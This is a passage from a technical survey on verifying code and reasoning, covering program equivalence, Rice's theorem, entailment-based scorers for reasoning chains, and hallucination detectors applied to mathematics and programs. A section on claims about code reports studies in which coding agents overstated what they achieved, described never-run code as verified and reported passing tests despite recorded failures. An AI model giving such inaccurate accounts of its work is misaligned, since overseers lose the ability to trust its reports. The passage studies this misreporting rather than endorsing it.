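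People also have to decide which differences between programs count. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 2,400 program pairs for testing language models, defines equivalence differently for each kind of program. For code that runs on graphics processors, it ignores rounding errors. For assembly code, it compares only the specified output registers (small storage slots in the processor), not other registers or memory. For contest solutions, it requires the same output on every input that the problem statement allows.

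### Why no general method can decide equivalence

No tool can always tell whether a Python function is equivalent to the formula for n ≥ 0. For any program A and input a, we can write a function that runs A on a, discards the result, and then returns n(n + 1)//2. This function is equivalent to the formula if A finishes on a, but not if A runs forever, because then it never returns anything. A tool that could always check equivalence could therefore tell whether any program finishes on any input. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it in every case.

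Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a much more general result, now known as Rice's theorem. In modern terms, no general method can decide whether a program's behavior has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. The theorem applies to meeting a particular specification whenever some programs meet it and others don't. A checker can still decide whether a program's text contains a loop, because that depends on how the program is written, not on how it behaves.

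Rice showed that the problem remains even for functions that always return a value. For example, given n, a function can run program A on input a for at most n steps, then return the formula's value plus 1 if A has finished, or the formula's value if it hasn't. This function always finishes, and it is equivalent to the formula exactly when A never finishes on a. If A finishes after a million steps, testing every n below a million will reveal no difference between the function and the formula.

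The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, so a checker that never gives a wrong answer must sometimes give no answer. Some programs can still be checked. Rice noted that special methods exist for particular functions, and the invariant above, for instance, proves that the loop agrees with the formula.

### Testing, symbolic execution and proof

A test runs the program on one input and compares the output with the expected one. Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". Trying every input would show their absence but is rarely practical. Dijkstra's example was a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. At tens of microseconds per multiplication, testing every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years.

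How much a test reveals depends on the input. The error in the faulty loop shows up for any positive n, but not for n = 0. Chern and colleagues found a similar gap in FacTool's generated tests. For one problem about strings, every test input was lowercase, so the tests couldn't reveal errors with capital letters. FacTool's majority vote on the expected output can also be wrong. In another problem, every solution used in the vote failed when the input was 0.

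Symbolic execution runs the program on a symbol instead of a number and records the condition that leads to each path through the code. If n is at most 0, the loop makes no passes and the program returns 0. A solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, can then search for an n of 0 or less for which the formula gives a different result. It might find n = −3. If the specification rules out negative numbers, only n = 0 is left on this path, and the two programs agree there.

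This covers infinitely many inputs at once, which no finite set of tests can do. But the loop runs a different number of times for each positive n, so each has its own path. A tool that stops after 100 passes has shown that the programs agree up to n = 100. Proving that they agree for every n requires something like the invariant, and finding one is often the hard part of a proof.

A proof covers every permitted input, but someone still has to check it. Wang and colleagues asked language models to judge whether pairs of programs were equivalent and to explain why. One pair computed a row of an image of the Mandelbrot set, a fractal. The original program reset the variables x and y after each pixel, while the optimized version reset them before the next one.

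Claude Opus 5.5 correctly concluded that the programs were equivalent, but part of its argument was that x and y had the same values in both programs every time the outer loop began a new pass. Wang and colleagues worked through one run in which (x, y) was (0, 0) in the original and (5, 0) in the optimized version at that point, which is enough to refute the step. GPT-6.1 Sol reached the same verdict but never stated how the variables were related between the two resets, although its argument depended on this relation. A single run could not fill that gap, because the relation has to hold in every run.

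To avoid reconstructing such arguments by hand, Wang and colleagues had models write proofs from extended Hoare triples, each of which describes two pieces of code together. They tested five models on 200 equivalent pairs in two small languages with unfamiliar rules. Every model gave the correct verdict on at least 66% of the tasks, but the share of accepted proofs ranged from 36% to 94% before any feedback. The verdicts are weak evidence of understanding, since a model that always answered "equivalent" would have been right every time.

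The models could also leave claims unproved and have a solver check them. Of GPT-6 Luna's first attempts in which the solver confirmed every such claim, 14.3% still contained a false link between claims. This is direct evidence that checking the parts of an argument about code separately can miss an error in how they fit together.

In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) described proof and testing as mutually supportive, and called it a mistake to have presented proof as an alternative to testing forty years earlier. Testing can reveal problems that a proof can't, because a proof doesn't protect against errors in the specification. If the specification for the sum requires n ≥ 0 and the rest of the software sometimes passes in −3, the software may fail even though the proof is valid.

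### Claims about code

Programs can come with sentences that a checker can label true or false. Programmers write comments and documentation, and language models add explanations of which library functions they used and what they fixed. Checking these sentences can be useful, but it is a different task from checking the program.

Suppose the faulty loop comes with the comment "The sum of the integers from 1 to n is n(n + 1)/2." The comment is true and easy to confirm in an encyclopedia, but the function still returns 10 for n = 5. The correct loop could also have a false comment, such as one saying that it takes the same time for every n.

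Checking statements about libraries has a similar limit. Language models sometimes call functions that don't exist, and looking them up in the library's documentation can catch this. But it wouldn't catch the error in `sum(range(n))`, which uses two real Python functions and also returns 10 for n = 5, because `range(5)` runs from 0 to 4.

Documentation can become part of a check if it is precise enough. Hoare proposed documenting each subroutine with assertions about its variables before and after it runs. Programmers adopted assertions, but Hoare later found that developers at Microsoft used them mainly to detect errors during tests. Adding `assert total == n*(n + 1)//2` before the return statement would stop the faulty function at n = 5 but not at n = 0, so an assertion used this way is still a test.

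*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined false or misleading reports by coding agents, which are language models that edit and run software by themselves. Of the unfaithful claims, 235, or 69.3%, overstated what the agent had achieved. In one case, an agent had to make sure that database tables kept the same indexes, which speed up searches, whether the tables were new, rebuilt or recovered. Two tests passed, and the agent reported that all tasks were complete. But the tests didn't cover tables that already had a certain kind of key, and for those tables the code returned early without restoring the indexes.

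Comparing an agent's report with its log can easily expose some unsupported claims. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents had to build other agents, six reports on the new agents contained such claims. Four of them described code as working or verified although it had never run in its final form. *AgentLens* (2026) also found final reports of passing tests or code checks despite recorded failures.

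A log of passing tests confirms the report that they passed, but it doesn't show that the program is correct. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) counted the requests that ten models failed on their first attempts at taking over existing work. In 59% of these failures (47% to 77% across models), the agent's last local test run had been clean. Checking the sentence "all tests pass" would therefore have missed many of the failures. The figures leave out successes, so they don't give the chance that code is wrong after a clean run.

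## Tests of entailment models on logic, numbers and mathematical text

Entailment models learned what counts as entailment from ordinary readers of English, whose standard is looser than logical consequence. The models may therefore be less suited to checking proofs than they seem, even though a proof can be seen as a series of judgements about what follows from what.

### What entailment models learn to predict

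The task took shape in the Recognizing Textual Entailment challenges, a series of public competitions that began in 2005. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) reprints the instructions for annotators. In the second challenge, a text entailed a hypothesis h if a typical reader "would infer that h is most likely true". Annotators had to accept very probable inferences and assume common knowledge, such as that a country's president is one of its citizens. For example, one text placed a man's office in Century City, and annotators had to accept that he worked there, although he might never go to the office.

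This standard suits news reports but not proofs. A reader who learns that p is a prime number can reasonably guess that p is odd, because 2 is the only even prime. A proof that takes this step is wrong, because the step fails for p = 2. The challenge data contain similar leaps. In one pair, the statement that a team conducted 60,643 interviews with adults is officially labelled as entailing that the team interviewed more than 60,000 adults. This doesn't strictly follow, because some adults may have given more than one interview.

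Arkoudas and Batzoglou distinguish three relations that go by the name of entailment in this field.

| Relation | Example | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | "Tom is tall and thin", so "Tom is tall" | The form of the sentences, whatever "tall" and "thin" mean |
| Semantic | "Tom is thin", so "Tom is not overweight" | The meanings of the words |
| Pragmatic | "Some students managed to pass the exam", so "Some students did not pass the exam" | What speakers usually intend |

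A proof can use formal entailment and, once its terms are defined, semantic entailment, but not pragmatic entailment. In mathematics, "some solutions of x² = 1 are real" is true even though all of them are, so a proof can't infer "not all" from "some".

Entailment datasets can mix all three, because the label is whatever typical annotators choose. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this "entailment by democracy". They consider it reasonable for studying how people use language, but warn that a model could score well by copying common reasoning mistakes. A model can even score well without comparing the two texts. Poliak notes that on the photo-caption dataset by Bowman and colleagues, a model given only the hypothesis did twice as well as always guessing the most common label.

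### Scoring a chain of reasoning

Researchers soon applied entailment models to reasoning anyway. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, introduced a set of automatic scores for the step-by-step reasoning that language models write, and two of the scores use an entailment model. Let $h_1,\dots,h_N$ be the steps, $s_1,\dots,s_T$ the sentences of the problem, and $p_c(a,b)$ the model's probability that $a$ and $b$ contradict each other. Then

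$$\text{self-consistency}=1-\max_{2\le i\le N}\;\max_{j<i}\;p_c(h_i,h_j),\qquad \text{source consistency}=1-\max_{i}\;\max_{j}\;p_c(h_i,s_j).$$

Both scores use a maximum instead of an average, so one clear contradiction is enough to fail the whole chain. But only contradictions lower them. The bad argument that √8 is irrational because √2 is irrational and 8 is a multiple of 2 contains no contradiction, so it could get a perfect score.

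Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *RECEVAL*, dealt with this by asking for entailment as well. They split each step into claims and treated one as the conclusion $c_i$ and the others as its premises $P_i$. With $p_e$ for the probability of entailment and $X$ for the statements in the problem,

$$\text{intra}_i=p_e(P_i,c_i),\qquad \text{inter}_i=1-\max_{r\,\in\,X\cup\{c_1,\dots,c_{i-1}\}}p_c(r,c_i).$$

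A chain's value for each score is the minimum over its steps. The first formula is close to a proof obligation, because it tests whether the premises together are enough, and a neutral pair scores low. However, it uses only premises within the step. In the √2 proof, the sentence "So b² is even, and therefore b is even" also depends on b being an integer, which is stated five sentences earlier.

Both teams used Somers' D to measure how well their scores separated flawed chains from sound ones. For two classes, Somers' D is twice the AUROC minus 1. The table converts some of their results to AUROC, where 0.5 is chance level.

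| Material | Errors | Scores | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank (short science explanations) | Planted | ROSCOE | 0.96 |
| MATH (competition problems) | Planted | ROSCOE | 0.67 |
| ProofWriter (deductions from simple rules) | Planted | ROSCOE | 0.64 |
| GSM8K (school math problems) | Logical errors labelled by people | ReCEval | 0.63 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic errors labelled by people | ReCEval | 0.62 |

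The entailment-based scores did well on short explanations of everyday science and poorly on logic and arithmetic. The ROSCOE figures overstate even this performance, because each figure is for the type of planted error that the scores caught best on that dataset. Golovneva and colleagues suggest that some planted errors, such as a changed operation or shuffled numbers, are hard for an entailment model to detect.

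Sentences were the best unit in one test. Prasad and colleagues planted "swap" errors in EntailmentBank and got an AUROC of 0.69 when they treated each sentence as a step, compared with 0.64 for single claims and 0.57 for the whole chain. But many sentences in that dataset contain both a premise and a conclusion, such as "gravity causes orbits, so gravity causes the moon to orbit earth". Splitting these sentences into single claims separates the conclusion from its premise.

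### Consistent in pairs but not together

The contradiction scores in ROSCOE and ReCEval compare two statements at a time, so they miss some contradictions in a chain of reasoning. For example, "x is less than y", "y is less than z" and "z is less than x" cannot all be true, but any two of them can be true together.

| Pair | Values that make both true |
|---|---|
| x < y and y < z | x = 1, y = 2, z = 3 |
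| y < z and z < x | y = 1, z = 2, x = 3 |
| z < x and x < y | z = 1, x = 2, y = 3 |

The three statements can't all be true, because together they imply that x is less than itself. But a perfect contradiction detector would give every pair a contradiction probability of 0, so the chain would get a self-consistency score of 1. A better entailment model can't fix this, because the formula only uses the model to compare statements in pairs.

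Checking three statements at a time still misses some contradictions, since any three inequalities in a circle of four are consistent. Trying every group is impractical because forty statements form 780 pairs but about 1.1 trillion groups of all sizes. A checker could put all forty into a single query, but it would then have to judge the whole argument at once, which splitting the text was meant to avoid.

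Pairwise comparison also causes false alarms. Together, "x is less than y" and "y is less than z" entail that x is less than z, but neither does alone. A tool that looks for a single earlier statement that entails the new one would reject this correct step. Proofs by contradiction fare even worse. If an entailment model treats the opening supposition of the √2 proof as a claim, it will correctly find that the supposition contradicts the conclusion, and the proof will score close to 0 even though it is correct.

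Biographies rarely expose these flaws. Two different birthplaces for the same person clash without the help of a third statement.

### Numbers

*EQUATE* (Ravichander, Naik and colleagues, 2019) tested nine entailment models on five sets of sentence pairs about quantities. Three sets came from real text, such as news articles and Reddit headlines, and the other two from math word problems. In one problem, Gary has $73 and spends $55 on a pet snake, and the model must decide whether it follows that he has $18 left.

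All nine models had been trained on MNLI, like the entailment model in SelfCheckGPT. On the 722 arithmetic pairs, where guessing gives 50%, none scored above 50.7%. The best model overall, OpenAI's original GPT, averaged only 5.8 points more across the five sets than always guessing the most common label. A simple program that extracted the numbers and calculated with them scored 71.5% on the arithmetic pairs, but did worse than GPT on the real text.

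Another experiment changed one number in the hypothesis of a news pair, for example from 79 people killed in a crash to 80. The hypothesis now contradicted the premise, but nearly all the words still matched. GPT's accuracy fell from 72% to 51%, while the program's rose from 75% to 98%. GPT had apparently relied more on the words than on the numbers.

These models are now obsolete, and later tests have large language models work with numbers directly. *Exposing Numeracy Gaps* (2025) still found weaknesses in arithmetic and comparison in models such as GPT-4. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar test to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3, and also measures how fragile their answers are when the numbers in a word problem change.

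Weak arithmetic is the easiest problem to fix in a proof checker, though, because the checker can pass calculations to a program. It is harder to check whether a calculation is the right one, as FacTool's error with the glasses showed.

### Mathematical prose

*Math Natural Language Inference* (de Paiva, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten language models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and several versions of Llama, on sentences about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Three team members took 31 sentences from the abstracts of papers. For each sentence, each of the three wrote one that it entails, one that contradicts it and one that is neutral, which made 279 pairs for the models to label. The models' overall accuracy ranged from 71% to 91%, but it depended heavily on the type of pair.

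| Correct label | Mean accuracy of the ten models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 91% | 61% to 99% |
| Entailment | 89% | 79% to 98% |
| Neutral | 68% | 48% to 85% |

Neutral pairs matter most for checking proofs. An invalid step doesn't follow from its premises, but it usually doesn't contradict them either, so a checker that labels neutral pairs as entailment will accept it.

Some of the mistakes come from dropping a condition, which would be serious in a proof, where conditions are often the assumptions in force. In one pair, the premise is that a certain object is known to have a property "in the nilpotent case", and the hypothesis is that the object is not known to have it. The pair is neutral because the hypothesis isn't limited to that case, but models labeled it a contradiction. In another pair, the premise is that magnetic monopoles form an abelian group (a kind of algebraic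 structure), and the hypothesis is that monopoles in general do. The models labeled this pair entailment, but the mathematicians labeled it neutral because the premise doesn't cover other monopoles.

GPT-4 also labelled pairs inconsistently. De Paiva and colleagues had it write pairs and later label a sample of 89 of them. Of the 29 pairs in the sample that it had written to be neutral, it labelled 12 (41%) as entailment. Some of these later labels may have been correct, since the mathematicians accepted only 83% of the labels that GPT-4 had intended for the sample.

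A cleaner check used the symmetry of contradiction. If A contradicts B, then B contradicts A, but the model changed its label for about a tenth of the contradictory pairs when the order changed. ROSCOE's self-consistency formula compares each pair of steps in only one order, so such a model could miss a contradiction that it would have found in the other order.

The scores probably overstate how well these models would check proofs. The writers avoided pairs that depended on knowing the mathematical concepts. When most of the first five models disagreed with the human label for a pair, the team removed the pair if it found it controversial. The sentences also came from abstracts, which describe results instead of deriving them.

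### Steps that a theorem prover rejects

Logic puzzles allow a stricter test, because a program can check whether a conclusion follows. Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, gave five language models sets of premises in English and asked whether a conclusion was true, false or uncertain. These answers correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral under the strict definition.

Each model reasoned in steps and listed, for each one, the type of inference and the premises or earlier steps it relied on. The system translated each step and its listed supports into first-order logic, a formal language with terms such as "all", "some" and "not". Prover9, an automated theorem prover, tried to derive the step from those supports alone. It failed more often on some types of inference than on others.

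| Type of step | Example | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction introduction | A; B; so A and B | 1.9% |
| Modus ponens | If A, then B; A; so B | 2.8% |
| Disjunctive syllogism | A or B; not A; so B | 4.0% |
| Universal instantiation | All dogs bark; so if Rex is a dog, Rex barks | 11.5% |
| Compound | Several inferences in one step | 21.5% |
| Semantic equivalence | The same claim in other words | 28.7% |

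A rejected step isn't necessarily wrong, because the prover checks the translation, not the English. In one case, a model was given the premise that Beijing is in northern China and inferred that it is not in southern China. Most readers would accept this, but no premise stated that a city can't be in both. The step relies on the meanings of the words, which the prover can't use unless a premise states them.

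In 25.5% of the rejected compound steps, the model's own explanation used a premise or earlier step that the model had left off the list, compared with 4.2% of the accepted ones. Larger steps therefore make it harder to tell what a conclusion depends on.

The system keeps the steps that pass. If the model's answer was "uncertain", the prover tries to settle the question from the original premises and those steps. The table gives the five models' average accuracy on FOLIO, a set of problems written by experts, and ProverQA, a set whose problems each need six to nine steps.

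| Method | FOLIO | ProverQA |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives only a label | 80.0% | 65.4% |
| The model writes steps, with no prover | 82.3% | 65.0% |
| The prover adds no steps | 86.9% | 77.0% |
| The prover adds all the model's steps | 85.2% | 77.0% |
| The prover adds only accepted steps | 88.4% | 78.8% |

The full system beat the strongest rival method by 5.3 points on FOLIO and 4.9 on ProverQA. But most of its gain over the model's own answers came from giving the prover another attempt at the problem, with or without the steps. Checking the steps added less than two further points. On ProofWriter, an easier set, translating the whole problem at once scored slightly higher than the full system (97.2% compared with 96.8%).

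Translation remains a weak point. The prover changed 378 answers, 52 of them to wrong ones. In 41 of these 52, the translated premises contradicted one another, so the prover could have proved anything. One common cause was an "either ... or" that allowed only one option in English but allowed both in the translation. The system also handles only first-order logic, without arithmetic, so ordinary mathematics needs a richer language such as Lean.

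### Whether larger models solve the problem

Many of these failures come from small or old models, and modern language models often avoid them on short problems. *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?* (2025) reports 94% accuracy on FOLIO with reasoning in plain text and 100% on a set of formal fallacies. Newer models also seem to have stopped guessing from the hypothesis alone. When de Paiva and colleagues replaced every premise with an unrelated true sentence, four models correctly answered "neutral" at least 96% of the time.

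They may also be less likely to report entailment where there is none. When the right answer was "uncertain", the models in *Prove What You Can* gave a definite answer in 8.3% of cases on FOLIO, 7.4% on ProverQA and 0.3% on ProofWriter. The models in the category theory test mislabelled about a third of neutral pairs. The tasks differ too much to compare directly, but the results from 2019 shouldn't count against a current model that has a strict definition in its prompt.

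Longer problems are still harder. Plain-text accuracy was 94% on FOLIO but only 44.5% on a set of difficult "zebra puzzles", where the solver has to combine many clues. The 65% on ProverQA is weaker evidence, because four of the five models were small, cheap versions, and the fifth, Grok 4.3, ran with low reasoning effort.

A more accurate judge also doesn't fix a bad formula. Prasad and colleagues replaced their entailment model with GPT-3.5 on 50 chains, and the correlations with three types of planted error changed by at most 0.03. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so this result alone is weak evidence. But a pairwise check would fail on the three inequalities even if the judge never made a mistake.

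### From isolated pairs to long proofs

Tests on isolated pairs supply the right premises, but a model checking a proof must first find them. Accuracy on such tests does not measure how well the model finds premises.

The mix of labels is different too. A third of the category theory pairs were entailments, whereas nearly all the steps in a competent proof are valid. Suppose that one step in 100 is invalid and GPT-4 makes mistakes at the same rates as on those pairs, where it missed 2.2% of the entailments and accepted 10.8% of the neutral pairs as entailments. Out of 10,000 steps, it would flag 89 of the 100 invalid ones and 218 of the 9,900 valid ones. About 71% of its warnings would be false, even though its accuracy on the pairs was 88.5%.

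Models may also judge an inference differently in a proof than in isolation. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often make errors in their own proofs that they reject when judging the same inference separately. They used this finding to measure how well a model's proofs agree with its separate entailment judgements, and found that even the best models were highly unstable.

Finally, individually valid steps don't necessarily form a proof. Canoğlu and Qara describe a chain about the restaurant Subway in which the prover rejected two steps because the premises didn't include the fact that Subway is a restaurant. It accepted three later steps that depended on the rejected ones, since each followed from its listed supports. On FOLIO, 12.8% of the accepted steps relied on a rejected one.

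Other chains were sound but unfinished. On ProverQA, the prover accepted every step in 71% of the chains where the model wrongly answered "uncertain", compared with 75% of those where it correctly answered "true" or "false". The wrong chains were shorter, averaging 4.9 steps instead of 8.7. A chain that stops halfway can still get a perfect score, whether a checker takes the mean, the minimum or the product of the step scores.

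## Sentence checkers run unchanged on mathematics and code

Testing an entailment model on separate pairs of statements shows which inferences it gets wrong, but not how much those mistakes affect a complete detection tool. Such a tool compares an output with many samples and averages the results, which could cancel many individual errors, or reinforce them if they all go in the same direction.

Early tests of sentence checkers used little mathematics or code, so they couldn't settle whether the checkers work there. Manakul and colleagues tested on biographies and suggested trying places and objects next, which would still be encyclopedic prose. A later experiment ran the same detectors on both biographies and competition mathematics. Another ran detectors designed for prose on computer programs, then replaced the component that compares meanings.

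### From biographies to competition mathematics

SelfCheck-Eval, first released as SelfCheckAgent, presents a set of hallucination detectors that need no outside source and tests them, along with the entailment variant of SelfCheckGPT, on two datasets. WikiBio contains GPT-3 biographies with 1,908 labelled sentences. The other dataset, which was new, contains responses by GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to 998 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

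The entailment variant did far worse on the mathematics. A perfect detector would score 100 on both measures in the table.

| | Biographies | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the precision-recall curve, accurate content | 66.08 | 17.45 |
| Ranking correlation | 74.14 | 5.32 |
| Share of items that are accurate | 27% | 13.7% |

The area under the precision-recall curve is roughly the average precision as recall goes from 0 to 1. Both are calculated from a list of all the items, sorted so that those the detector rates as most likely to be accurate come first. At each point in the list, precision is the share of the items so far that really are accurate, and recall is the share of all accurate items found so far.

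In a long list in random order, precision stays close to the share of accurate items in the whole collection, so chance level is about 27 for the biographies and 13.7 for AIME. The biography score of 66.08 is about 54% of the way from chance to a perfect score, while the AIME score of 17.45 is only about 4% of the way. The lower base rate explains some of the drop in score, but the detector was also barely better than a random ordering on AIME.

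The base rate also explains why detectors can score high at finding errors on AIME. Since 86.3% of the responses are wrong, a detector that returned random numbers would score about 86. An early version of the paper reported 94.89 for a detector that had GPT-4o reason step by step about whether a response was consistent with the samples. The same detector scored only 30.58 at finding correct responses. This is more than twice chance level, so the detector could partly tell correct responses from wrong ones, but most of the 94.89 came from how few responses were correct.

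If a stronger model got 90% of the responses right, the two numbers would be reversed, and random scores would give about 90 for accurate content and 10 for errors. This is realistic, because GPT-4o's results on AIME are badly out of date. *The Self-Verification Cliff* tested newer models on 86 AIME problems. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the smaller ones, produced at least one correct answer in eight attempts on 54.7% of the problems. When it had to choose an answer using its own judgement, it chose a correct one on only 41.9%. Newer models are much better at these problems, but they still often fail to recognize which of their solutions is right.

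### What else changed besides the subject

The comparison doesn't establish that mathematics makes sentence checkers fail, because the two collections differ in more than their subject.

The most important difference is that people labelled the biographies one sentence at a time, while each AIME label covers a whole response. A solution with nine good steps and one bad one gets a single label, and a detector has to find the bad step in a long text. Biographies might also be much harder to check if each passage had only one label and a single wrong date made it inaccurate.

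The unit of labeling also affects the correlation. For the biographies, a passage's human score is an average over about eight sentences, which reduces the effect of noise in the labels. A response with only one label doesn't get this benefit. This could explain part of the drop from 74.14 to 5.32, but a detector that gave useful information about whole solutions should still have had a correlation above 5.32.

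To separate the effects of subject and unit, researchers would need biographies with one label per passage, or AIME solutions with a label for every step. GPT-3 wrote the biographies and GPT-4o, a later generation of model, wrote the solutions, so ideally the same model would write both.

Another possible explanation, unrelated to sentences or entailment, is that sampling consistency relies on correct content recurring, and GPT-4o rarely solved these problems. If it solves a particular problem in one attempt out of eight, a correct response would be compared with 17 or 18 wrong ones among twenty samples. If several of those made the same mistake, even a perfect measure of agreement would rank that mistake above the correct solution. This won't happen on every problem, since some of the roughly 137 correct responses must be to easy problems that the model solves nearly every time. But it could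 lower the scores considerably, and better entailment judgements wouldn't help.

### Attempts to repair the detectors

SelfCheck-Eval tried three kinds of training to close the gap between biographies and mathematics. It fine-tuned the entailment model, training it further on new examples. It also tried preference learning, in which a model learns from pairs of a better and a worse output, and process supervision, in which a model learns from labels on individual steps. The gap persisted in every case.

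Failed repairs are weaker evidence than successful ones, because more data or better training might have worked. Still, the failure of process supervision suggests that the size of a whole response isn't the only problem. If it were, training on steps should have made a big difference. Step labels don't give a detector the mathematical ability to tell a valid step from an invalid one, and they don't show which earlier statements a step relies on.

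Recent models often notice a mistake partway through a solution and correct it, which also causes problems for step scores. *Global-Local Confidence Fusion for Hallucination Detection in Mathematical Reasoning Task* points out that methods based on trained models often ignore this self-correction. If a solution's score is the minimum over its steps, the abandoned step lowers the score even though the final argument doesn't depend on it.

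That paper's remedy, ConfFuse, computes confidence as a weighted combination of two scores. A model trained by preference learning rates the whole chain of reasoning. A process reward model scores each step, and ConfFuse uses the lowest of these scores. For instance, if the whole solution scores 0.9 and its worst step scores 0.1, equal weights give 0.5. Including the minimum preserves the warning about a bad step, while the score for the whole chain can offset a false alarm. But a weighted sum doesn't show whether the bad step was corrected or the rest of the solution merely looked good. To distinguish these cases, a checker has to determine whether later steps still use the bad one.

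### Comparing programs with an entailment model

The experiment on programs has a cleaner design, and it comes from some of the researchers who had compared consistency scorers on biographies. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 1,711 programming problems: 1,055 contest problems in Python, 386 basic exercises in Java and 270 questions in SQL, a language for retrieving data from databases. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three versions of Gemini 2.5 (Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite).

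For each problem, a model wrote one main program and ten more samples. A Python or Java program counted as correct if it passed all the tests, and an SQL query if its output matched that of a reference query. Each detector had to rank the correct main programs above the incorrect ones without running any of them.

One of the detectors was ordinary semantic entropy, with a model trained on MNLI deciding which programs mean the same thing. Bouchard and colleagues then replaced this entailment model with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it whether two programs would produce the same outputs for the same inputs. This measure is functional entropy. The main program starts the first group, and each sample joins the first group whose representative the judge calls equivalent, or starts a new one. With $P(C)$ for the share of the $m+1$ programs in group $C$,

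$$FE=-\sum_{C}P(C)\log P(C),\qquad \text{confidence}=1-\frac{FE}{\log(m+1)}.$$

Suppose that eleven programs fall into groups of 7, 3 and 1. The entropy is

$$-\tfrac{7}{11}\log\tfrac{7}{11}-\tfrac{3}{11}\log\tfrac{3}{11}-\tfrac{1}{11}\log\tfrac{1}{11}\approx 0.29+0.35+0.22=0.86.$$

The largest possible entropy for eleven programs is log 11, or about 2.40, so the confidence is 1 − 0.86/2.40 = 0.64. If a judge puts the same eleven programs into one group, the entropy is 0 and the confidence is 1. The formula can't correct this, because it depends only on the sizes of the groups.

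Bouchard and colleagues also tried summarising the same judgements in two simpler ways, by counting the groups and by taking the share of samples equivalent to the main program.

| Score | Groups of 7, 3 and 1 | One group of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence from entropy | 0.64 | 1 |
| Confidence from the number of groups | 0.80 | 1 |
| Equivalence rate, main program among the 7 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Equivalence rate, main program among the 3 | 0.20 | 1 |
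| Equivalence rate, main program alone | 0 | 1 |

The first two scores don't depend on which group the main program belongs to. They measure how much the model's programs for a problem vary, so the main program gets a confidence of 0.64 even if none of the ten samples agrees with it. The equivalence rate comes closer to checking the program the user will see.

On Python and SQL, the entailment model put all the programs for a problem into one group more than 80% of the time, so most programs received the same confidence, 1, whether they were right or wrong. GPT-4o-mini solved only 21% of the SQL problems, or about 57 of the 270. If 80% of these problems produced a single group, the detector gave full confidence to 216 queries, of which at least 159 were wrong.

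The correct and faulty summing loops from earlier differ only by "+ 1", which makes this failure less surprising. An entailment model that has trouble distinguishing 79 deaths from 80 is unlikely to detect that difference, and its training on ordinary written and spoken English would not help it work out what the "+ 1" does.

### The effect of replacing one component

Functional entropy performed much better than the version with the entailment model. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models. The entailment column covers two scores, the entropy and the number of groups.

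| Language | Programs that were correct | Grouping by entailment | Functional entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 51% to 91% | 0.50 to 0.53, with one exception | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| Java | 48% to 57% | 0.48 to 0.56 | 0.63 to 0.70 |
| SQL | 21% to 45% | 0.47 to 0.58 | 0.67 to 0.84 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception on Python, where grouping by entailment reached 0.74. The equivalence rate did about as well as functional entropy on Python, ranging from 0.83 to 0.87.

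This is stronger evidence than the comparison between biographies and AIME because both columns use the same problems, programs, labels and entropy formula. Differences in difficulty, base rate or generation of model therefore can't explain the gap. AUROC is also unaffected by the share of correct programs, so its chance level is the same for every collection.

Low accuracy alone doesn't explain the poor scores on AIME, because a consistency check can work even when the model is usually wrong. Functional entropy got its best SQL result, 0.84, on GPT-4o-mini, which was wrong 79% of the time. Low accuracy may, however, do less damage for programs than for AIME answers, if wrong queries tend to differ from one another.

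Both detectors compared whole programs, so the gain came from a better comparison, and the replacement doesn't test whether the sentence is the right unit. The gain supports the narrower claim that entailment is the wrong relation for code, or at least that this entailment model can't be relied on to measure the right one.

Even that claim needs some care, because the question changed and the new judge is also a newer and much more capable model. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether one program entails another might have recovered some of the gain. That would be a useful test, though it isn't obvious what entailment between programs means.

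With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, AUROC values were within 0.02 of those from the original judge. GPT-4o-mini was worse by up to 0.07, with the largest loss in the equivalence rate on SQL. But when GPT-4o-mini judged its own Python programs, functional entropy still had an AUROC of 0.84. GPT-4o-mini solved only about half of the Python problems, so a judge doesn't need to be especially strong to be useful. But all three judges are general language models trained on code, unlike the entailment model.

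### Where the entailment model kept some signal

The near-chance results apply to grouping, but the entailment model's raw probabilities still contained some information. Bouchard and colleagues averaged its probability of no contradiction between the main program and each sample, and this score reached 0.70 to 0.71 on Python and 0.67 to 0.79 on SQL.

Grouping discards information that a ranking can use. Suppose the model gives one pair of programs a contradiction probability of 0.05 and another 0.30. If it classifies the programs in each pair as having the same meaning, both pairs count the same in the entropy formula, but the raw scores still rank the first pair as more alike.

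That remaining signal could be little more than similarity of wording. CodeBLEU, which compares the text, syntax and data flow of two programs but not their behavior, reached 0.74 to 0.81 on Python, higher than the raw entailment score. A model with high confidence in a solution may write similar programs each time, so similarity can be a sign of correctness.

CodeBLEU is also a harder baseline for functional entropy to beat than a detector that scores 0.5. On Python, functional entropy beat it by between 0.02 and 0.11. On Java, CodeBLEU was clearly ahead for Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.69 compared with 0.63), the two tied for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and functional entropy was slightly ahead for the other three models. Judging equivalence therefore improves a lot on grouping by entailment, but much less on measuring how closely programs resemble each other.

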